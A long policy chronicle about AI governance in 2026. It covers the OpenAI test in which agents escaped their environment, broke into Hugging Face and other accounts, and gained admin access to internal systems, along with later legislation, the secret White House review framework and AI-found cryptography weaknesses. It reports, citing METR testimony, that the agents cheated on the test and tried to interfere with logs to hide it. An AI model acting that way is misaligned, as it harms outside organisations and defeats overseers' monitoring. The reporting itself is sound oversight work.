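Altman's "many changes" are the largest gap in the public account because OpenAI did not say what they were. They could have been repairs to serious weaknesses that CAISI found, which would be a strong argument for government testing, or small adjustments that delayed a useful product for two weeks. OpenAI could have described them in general terms without helping attackers. Anthropic had done so a week earlier, when it explained what its new classifier blocked, how often it worked and what drawbacks it had for ordinary users.

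## July 2026: OpenAI briefs Washington after its agents attack outside companies

On 8 July 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, agents in one of its internal security tests got onto the internet without permission. Within days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. The following week Sam Altman went to Washington to brief officials and senators on OpenAI's next model.

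### The incident

The test measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its products' safeguards to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to solve the test problems and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the safeguards in the customer version.

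Press accounts disagreed about a second target. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) named Modal Labs, a New York company that rents out computing power. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the agents had hacked a Modal customer and that the company's own platform "was not compromised in any way". OpenAI's report supports Bubna's account, stating that the agents took over an application a customer was running on Modal's servers, then used it to help attack Hugging Face.

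The agents also used login details they had found online to enter accounts elsewhere. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported four such accounts on four services in connection with the Hugging Face attack, and a few more in other tests.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack with their agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. More details emerged over the next two months.

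| Date | What became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Somebody had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents had done it during a test | OpenAI |
| 28 July | The agents had also entered accounts on other services | OpenAI |
| Late August | OpenAI staff had investigated related activity in June and early July | OpenAI |
| By 9 September | Agents calling themselves OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website | Outside researchers |

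Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, raised the German posts in a letter to Altman (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Kahn (2026) dates OpenAI's two technical reports to the last week of August. So when Altman met senators on 29 July, the public knew only the first three items, and OpenAI was still investigating.

### Altman's visit

OpenAI had not planned the trip as a response to the attack. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Brief White House on OpenAI Models' Impact on Work* cites a Bloomberg report from 21 July, the day of the disclosure, in which Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, described a briefing on coming models and how they affect work.

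On 29 July Altman met senators including the Ohio Republicans Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted and the Georgia Democrat Raphael Warnock. Altman told reporters that the hack had come up "a little bit" but was not the focus of the meetings. He said OpenAI had held many other meetings about the incident but did not say with whom.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had separately arranged to meet Altman and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia within days of the disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*. His spokesperson would not give the agenda. Warner may have wanted to discuss the attack more than the other senators did, but neither side has described the conversation.

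Altman also met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS summarised. CNBC expected him to meet Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Altman's "No. 1 topic" with the administration was a preview of Astra, OpenAI's next family of models. The article did not mention a demonstration or say whether any official could try the models.

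According to *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026), Altman planned to talk about a model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, and about "teams of agentic AI", or groups of agents that work together on a task. OpenAI was also presenting its models as good value. Its policy newsletter, *From Capability to Utility*, measured progress in "useful intelligence per dollar", which accounts for how much work a model does, how quickly and reliably it works, and what it costs.

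Before the visit, Axios wrote that Altman would seek "speedy approval of a model that just hacked a real company", and Constantin repeated the claim. OpenAI denied this in its 28 July update, stating that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The July denial was accurate, but it covered only the attack on Hugging Face and may have sounded broader. OpenAI disclosed in its August report that in a separate incident on 19 July, another internal model had gained administrator access to some of the company's own research systems. That model was from the same family as Astra but had different later training. Officials considering Astra would surely have wanted to know about the incident, but there is no public record of whether Altman told them.

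Astra's main selling point was also close to the cause of the July incident. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and its agents behaved that way during the incident. Chris Painter, who runs METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A senator who wanted to know whether teams of agents would be useful to a business therefore had good reason to spend more than "a little bit" of the meeting on the incident.

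On 31 July, two days after Altman's meetings on Capitol Hill, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to ask him for a briefing on the attack. In the letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they said they were concerned that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They also raised the problem that when a company under attack asks an AI model to help examine the damage, the model's safeguards can block the request because it looks like hacking. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI gave them the briefing.

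### A preview, an incident report and a lobbying visit

Altman's meetings combined three kinds of business, and officials needed something different for each.

When officials are briefed on an upcoming product, they mainly need time to prepare, which they had lacked in January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the people Altman met had about five weeks. That was long enough for an agency to write basic guidance on teams of agents, but probably too short to learn how such teams behave in a hospital or a tax office, particularly for officials who had only heard a description.

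Officials need an incident report with dates and records that show which organisations the agents entered, when staff first noticed something wrong and what they did about it. The people who ran the test and handled the alerts are best placed to answer, and Hugging Face could have checked their account against its own. The company also has to follow up with corrections. OpenAI called its first findings preliminary, which was fair on 21 July, but anyone who relied on a conversation that month had an incomplete picture.

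There was also little reason to keep this part private, apart from the details of unpatched flaws. OpenAI published most of the sequence of events within six weeks and presented some of its findings at Black Hat, a large security conference.

Chief executives normally lobby when they visit, and officials can handle it if they know what the company wants and also hear from people who want something else. OpenAI wanted a quick review of Astra. Semafor reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft of the voluntary review process. Lutnick was important to persuade because his department runs the main test centre and had shut down Anthropic's models in June.

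But the review would probably not have prevented the July attack at any speed. The June order covers models being prepared for release, while the research model that led the attack had no release date and the failure happened inside OpenAI's test environment. Lawmakers worried about another escape needed to ask how companies run their tests, which a discussion of Astra's approval could easily leave out.

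A company that covers all this in one meeting can decide how to divide the time. Altman had an impressive new model to describe and an embarrassing incident to explain, and by his own account he spent less time on the incident. But because he was already in the building, the senators could ask him about the attack eight days after the disclosure without arranging a hearing.

Altman's tone also changed during the visit. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he now backed legislation to slow AI development. Axios reported that he had talked with the White House about tools to "pace" AI, with the government making the decisions. But according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, he did not discuss specific bills. Several that he could have endorsed were already before Congress.

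### The bills

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the bill would let federal authorities halt an AI model if it escaped human control or threatened human life, critical infrastructure or the economy.

A power to halt a model is useful only if somebody knows there is an emergency. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. A federal official with a kill switch would not have known which company to call. The attack was over by the time OpenAI realized its agents were responsible. The power might still help in a longer emergency, but it would require better monitoring inside the companies and a duty to report quickly.

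Six House members from both parties proposed a separate bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Such audits might have helped in July if they had covered OpenAI's test environment as well as the models.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, tried to address the failure more directly. In late August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he wanted to add rules on containment (the measures that keep a model inside its test environment) to the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill already before the House. He was pushing for a September markup, where a committee would amend the bill and vote on it.

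A fourth proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act of 3 September, instead targeted organisations that deploy agents. It would have NIST write standards for them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such standards could help a bank that gives an agent access to its files, but the July agents escaped from a developer's laboratory.

During Altman's visit, President Trump told reporters "We're looking at controls", though he did not want to stop companies from building new models. On 7 August he complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", The Jerusalem Post reported.

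### The House Democrats' letters

House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August. Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led the 29 who wrote to OpenAI, and 22 signed the letter to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Both groups wanted Congress to hold hearings.

The members asked OpenAI how it monitored agents during tests and whether the agents had evaded its safety controls. They cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests. If that was true, the company had a problem with its procedures as well as its models' behaviour.

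After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had got into outside companies' systems. According to an article from Representative Lieu's office, an outside vendor had mistakenly given those models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out. The members asked Anthropic what safety protocols it had introduced since. Closer checks on vendors might have been enough for Anthropic, but OpenAI also had to deal with agents that worked around its controls.

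There is no public record of a reply from either company. In its August reports, OpenAI answered some of the questions, including how it had detected the agents and what it would change. Unlike a private reply, the reports were available to everyone. But OpenAI chose what to include, and the members could not make it answer the rest because they all belonged to the House minority party and did not control any committee that could demand answers.

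### What an investigation adds

The company decides what to tell officials in a briefing, but officials running an investigation can use the law to get the information they decide they need.

On 29 September, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, proposed in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) that the government evaluate "systemic failures" in order to write meaningful regulation. This would go beyond finding out what went wrong at OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests, so an investigator could look for weaknesses the companies shared and for rules that would address them.

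Congress has strong tools for such work. A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and can hold anyone who ignores it in contempt. A witness who lies under oath can be prosecuted for perjury. Some lies to Congress are crimes even when the speaker isn't under oath, but the law applies much more clearly to a formal inquiry than to a conversation in a senator's office.

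OpenAI's own report illustrates why these tools matter. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to the same kind of security test and saw that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of that service, and they shut it down. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet the next day.

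According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board at the time. But around 26 May, another team inside OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and getting internet access they should not have had. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but it did not explain why they had not.

An executive giving a briefing could just repeat the report's wording. An investigator could request the May team's messages and the June alert, then ask the person who let the test continue, under oath, whether they worried about delaying the research and whether similar alerts had come to nothing before. Documents from the time are especially valuable because the people who wrote them did not know an attack would follow, so they had less reason to present themselves well.

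Blumenthal asked such questions without these powers in his letter of 9 September. He requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped and acted without permission, and quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. He also asked whether OpenAI had limited the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The New York Times had reported that OpenAI set the terms of the review and gave the reviewers data covering only one week. Blumenthal set a deadline of 24 September, but no answer has become public.

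House Democrats meanwhile wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, asking for the heads of the companies to testify under oath. Gizmodo pointed out that Johnson could not issue a subpoena himself because that power belongs to committees, though his support might have persuaded one to act. A year earlier, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had argued for a House select committee on AI that could put witnesses under oath, hold public hearings and hire its own staff (Lieu, 2025). The staff may be the most important part, because a committee can do little with thousands of pages of server logs without people who can read them.

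Others wanted to give the job to a specialist agency. Common Dreams quoted a proposal for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. The board can issue subpoenas and hire outside experts, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records after a crash. A similar duty would matter for AI. OpenAI wiped and rebuilt the machines it knew the agents had taken over, which was a sensible repair but can destroy evidence if nobody copies it first.

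OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and Congress needed an investigation to find out why the staff who saw the warning signs had not prevented it. Investigations take months, people who fear prosecution speak through lawyers, and a company may share less in private once it expects its statements to be subpoenaed. For these reasons, a friendly briefing is probably better for getting advance notice of a new model.

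### The September hearing

On 30 September, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its chairman was Josh Hawley, who had skipped Schumer's private forum in 2023. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. Altman had met several senators in private two months earlier.

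Painter was the most useful witness on the incident. His organisation, METR, had reviewed the agents' behaviour. In July, OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Painter told the senators that the agents had also found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, including by attempting to interfere with logs. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. The two accounts are compatible, but Painter's is more worrying for anyone who relies on logs to supervise agents. The public heard it from an outside reviewer because OpenAI had given METR access.

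Another witness, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that many criminal laws require proof of human intent, which is hard to apply when an agent acts on its own. He suggested strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of damage even if it was not careless. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos testified that many small utilities lacked the staff to monitor their own networks, and asked for a clearer federal contact during attacks. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public.

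The session included a familiar argument about whether stricter rules would help China. No OpenAI witness attended to explain why the June test had continued. Hawley could have sought a subpoena for Altman, but Liu does not report one.

A court may get the documents first. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If a judge lets the case proceed, the group can demand internal records and question OpenAI's employees under oath.

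## August to October 2026: Review rules shown only to the companies

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the review process promised in the June executive order was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The test of hacking ability and the scores that trigger a review were classified, as the order had intended. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that day that the framework around them was not classified. Even so, the White House would not publish it, identify who had read it or give a date for its first use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

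In June officials had limited two companies' releases without written rules. The officials now had rules, but apparently only companies invited to the White House could learn what they were.

### The meeting of 4 August

The next day staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, discussed the framework with the Office of the National Cyber Director. The fullest account is 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The White House confirmed that it would give the details to the companies at the meeting but not to the public.

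Officials had good reason to hold such a meeting, because companies have to ask how a new process will work in practice. But officials could have published the text before meeting with them.

It was not clear whether the text was final. 高 reports that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The government has since dated the document 31 July, a day before the deadline in the order, so the open points may have concerned how to apply it. The White House also had not put one official in charge. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was leading the work with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, so a company that disagreed with a decision might not have known which of them to contact.

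### What is known of the terms

A week before the meeting, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed three open questions: how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. The meeting partly answered the second question.

The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, people familiar with it told the Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Developers are to submit these models for testing before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The same people warned that a company and the White House could disagree about what counts as state of the art.

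| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Which developers does it cover? | American makers of closed models |
| What brings a model under review? | State-of-the-art hacking ability, with a classified threshold |
| Who decides? | The director of the NSA, according to the June order |
| How long can the government have the model first? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| What does a company learn about its result? | Unknown, beyond the order's phrase "as appropriate" |
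| What happens if testers find a serious problem? | Unknown |
| Can a company appeal? | Unknown |
| Can it show the model to foreign governments? | Unknown |

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) raised the last of these questions in October. The answer matters a good deal to Britain, whose testers depend on American companies for access to new models.

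The exemption for open-weight models is the best-sourced term. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption separately in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to 高, two people at the meeting said that presidential advisers had told the companies the exemption would hold for the time being.

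The exemption looks backwards on security grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June because the model ran on servers the company controlled, but no developer can recall a model that people have downloaded. A review before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one. The unrestricted models that House members questioned in April were probably open-weight, since disabling a model's refusals in that way requires access to the weights.

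The exemption does little harm as long as open American models are worse at hacking than the best closed ones, because the open models would fall below the threshold. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft also argue that open models strengthen cyber defence and stop a few companies with closed models from dominating the market. But if an open model did reach the threshold, the government would apparently have no agreed way to see it before release.

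### Requests for the document

Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House, asking what criteria it used to evaluate models and questioning the grounds for the June restrictions on Anthropic. According to 高's summary of the letter, they wanted clear rules instead of shifting instructions from the White House, and offered to write those rules into law.

Pressure to release the framework grew in September, when more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In October two Democratic senators asked administration officials how much the industry had influenced the text (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The question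 was fair because the three companies most likely to face a review had all seen a draft. The White House is not known to have answered either group of senators.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, with exceptions. It sued on 1 September. In Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

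The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus published extracts but learned little from the pages except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On 30 October the government refused to release anything more, although it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had to supply an index of what it was withholding. The index covers 30 records and 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site.

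One record is the seven-page framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order from 24 May, which the government cited when asked for the framework's legal basis. That draft predates the order Trump signed, so officials either wrote no later legal analysis or did not list it.

The other 28 records are messages, dated 25 June to 17 September, in which the government told AI companies which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. The index suggests that officials were approving the customers before general release, although a White House official had insisted in July that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

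Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November. The White House is not known to have published or replaced the framework since.

### Which parts need to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If they were public, a developer could train a model on the answers, or the answers could end up in its training data by accident, and the score would mean little. OpenAI blocked several websites for this reason when it tested Deep Research in 2025. Some questions may also describe flaws that nobody has fixed, or hacking methods that American intelligence agencies use.

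The exact threshold is a harder case. Companies that know the threshold could train their models to score just below it to avoid a review, but they can't plan release dates without knowing it. The order partly addresses this by letting a developer ask whether its model qualifies. Officials could also publish the kinds of task in the test without the questions, as examiners do for most professional qualifications.

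None of this applies to the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing which official signs a decision, how many days the official has or where a company can appeal, and a model cannot score better because its developer has read the appeal rules. The public June order already names the NSA director and gives the 30-day limit, and no harm has been reported.

The government nevertheless claimed that it could not safely release any part of the seven pages. It said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and relied on an exemption that protects only properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the August reports that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain classified passages, but in the second case they could have blanked those out and released the rest.

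They also cited a 2015 law that protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government, and an exemption for internal deliberation. The 2015 law is a rather poor fit for a framework that officials wrote themselves. Protecting deliberation is a good reason to withhold drafts, because officials need to be able to propose bad ideas and drop them, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the version they adopted and are asking companies to follow.

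The list of trusted partners falls in between. The government said it had drawn the names from companies' confidential customer lists, and a hacker might well want to know which organisations hold a powerful unreleased model. But Anthropic named its main Project Glasswing partners in April. Officials could publish how they choose partners, how many there are and which industries they come from without naming any.

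The hidden procedure disadvantages some companies more than others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that it favours the large companies that have read it, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Those developers lose little while the exemption lasts, but without a public text they can't know when it might end. A start-up building a closed model is worse off, because it may have to prepare for a review without knowing what the testers will ask for, while its largest competitors have commented on the draft.

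Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised a safety concern afterwards. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the arrangement a system of soft compliance, because a company can't realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. If she is right, companies have a stronger claim to see the rules than they would if they were free to refuse.

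Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret criteria were "fertile ground for corruption" and for mistakes that openness could have prevented. There is no public evidence of corruption in these reviews, but outsiders would have trouble finding any because they cannot compare a decision with the rule it was supposed to follow.

### The review of Astra

The public learns little when a review goes well, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Altman had previewed in Washington in July. Shortly before the release on 3 September, Altman confirmed in an interview that the administration had reviewed the model. He called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). He also said that working closely with the American and British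 test centres would become more important as models improved.

Astra was a serious test of the process because it was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability. At that level, the company requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below that level in June, but officials still limited Sol to about 20 customers at first.

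The government said much less than Altman did. Axios quoted no official on what the testers had found, and reported that the White House had no plan to publish the framework. Lutnick, whose department runs the main test centre, interviewed Altman on stage at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, in front of technology ministers from other countries. His department is not known to have published any findings on Astra.

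It is also unclear whether the review changed anything. Altman mentioned "many changes" after the GPT-5.6 talks, without describing them, but he mentioned none in the published interview about Astra. The testers may have found no problems, or OpenAI may have fixed them without saying so publicly.

Astra came out exactly 30 days after the August meeting, which would fit a government preview of the full permitted length but doesn't establish one. No start date is public, and the 30 days in the order end when trusted partners get a model, not when the public does. Ramkumar reported in early August that OpenAI had delayed its latest tools while officials completed the framework. Those tools could be Astra or GPT-5.6.

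Outsiders could test the version of Astra that OpenAI had put on sale, but they could not tell whether the government had made it safer, because they had no earlier version to compare it with. They also could not confirm which agencies had tested Astra, for how long, whether the NSA had classed it as a covered model, or whether any partners had received it early. The government's last message about trusted partners is dated two weeks after Astra's release, so officials were still clearing partners then, for a model that the index does not name.

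The June order concerns what a user could do to other people's computers with a model. Nothing public shows whether the reviewers also asked about the 19 July incident inside OpenAI, which involved another model from the Astra family. If they didn't, that omission would matter even if the review was otherwise thorough.

OpenAI could have published a page on Astra like Anthropic's June post on Fable 5. The dates of the review and a general account of any changes the testers wanted would not have helped an attacker.

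### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September President Trump, several cabinet members and Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch at the White House with technology executives including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei and Jeff Bezos. Later that day the White House published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

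Under its four-point plan, each company is to:

- monitor its models' abilities and their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended;
- give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems;
- submit to independent outside assessment;
- have an independent committee of its board review reports on these controls.

The Commitment did not replace the August framework, which the government was still defending in court a month later. The Commitment deals with a company's internal controls, which had failed at OpenAI before the July attack on Hugging Face. Stronger oversight staff and a board committee that reads their reports might have led the company to act on the warning signs in June.

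But nobody outside a company can make it keep these promises. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. When asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers and so might have had some power over a broken public promise.

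The published accounts also mention no duty to send the audits to the government or the public. A committee of directors may be independent of the managers, but it still answers to the company's shareholders.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thought the agreement a positive step in many ways, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start", and it includes the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

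Mark Warner tried to do so the same day. On the Senate floor, he asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Under this procedure, a bill passes without a vote unless a senator objects.

| | August framework | Joint Commitment | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the terms? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None reported | At least 45 days, by law |
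| Who checks the company | Government testers | Its own staff, outside auditors and a board committee | A federal safety board |
| Reporting of incidents | Unknown | None reported | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent threats to national security |
| Legal force | None of its own, but refusal is risky | None | Enforceable standards |

Even Warner's 72-hour deadline would have done little during the July attack, since OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

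Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting to it. He said it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". That concern is reasonable after June, when the department shut down two models with one letter. But it applies at least as strongly to the August framework, in which no independent judge is known to have any role. Cruz also warned Congress not to legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

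Some Republicans wanted binding rules as well. In the Washington Post that day, Josh Hawley called for mandatory national security tests before release, and Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Johnson promised only that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

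## December 2026: AI companies report weaknesses in cryptography to governments first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

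*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the private talks had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's test centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

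Cryptographers often call an algorithm broken as soon as somebody finds an attack that takes fewer steps than expected, even if no computer could carry it out. The best known non-quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography, which many websites use, takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A new attack that took 2<sup>100</sup> steps would be roughly 270 million times faster but still impractical. Attacks tend to improve, though, so cryptographers try to replace a weakened algorithm early. Neither company has published a step count, so outsiders can't tell how close a practical attack is.

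### The warnings of 2 to 5 December

The public first heard of the discoveries from the government on 2 December, when the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting cryptography now in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of which also protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

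The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's own notice had called the threat "significant". Both statements can be right, though many readers thought they contradicted each other. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, so an attack that becomes practical years from now would still expose a military secret sent today. Most people's card payments don't need to stay secret that long.

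Anthropic had unintentionally added to the confusion by publishing papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newer standards, on 30 November. The papers included a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer, and many people assumed that the NSA was responding to this work. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, told journalists on 3 December that the secret discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the discovery was unrelated to Anthropic's papers.

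Their joint statement was partly meant to calm people down. The White House shared it along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Bank accounts are not being drained," an unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers have a standard process for handling such secrets, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder confirms that the flaw is real, usually by building a demonstration, and then reports it privately to the software's maker. If the maker does not answer, or the flaw affects several makers' products, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CISA to contact them.

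The maker then reproduces the flaw and starts working on a patch. The finder and the maker agree on a publication date, and many finders allow 90 days. When the patch is ready, the maker releases it with a public notice. The finder may hold back the technical details for a few more weeks to give customers time to install the patch.

If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder usually publishes the flaw anyway. Customers can then protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. The deadline also gives the maker a reason to hurry. Without one, a company could keep an embarrassing flaw secret for years while criminals found it on their own.

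The method can work even for widely used software. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Much of the internet was exposed, but the group of volunteers who maintained the code could release a corrected version. No single group can do that for the December weaknesses.

| | A flaw in one program | The December weaknesses |
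|---|---|---|
| Whom the finders told | The program's maker | The US government |
| Who can fix it | The maker, with a patch | Everyone who runs an affected system, by changing the algorithm |
| How long that takes | Often weeks or months | Years for most organisations |
| When the finders publish the details | After the patch or at the deadline | No date or condition announced |

### Why mathematics is harder to patch

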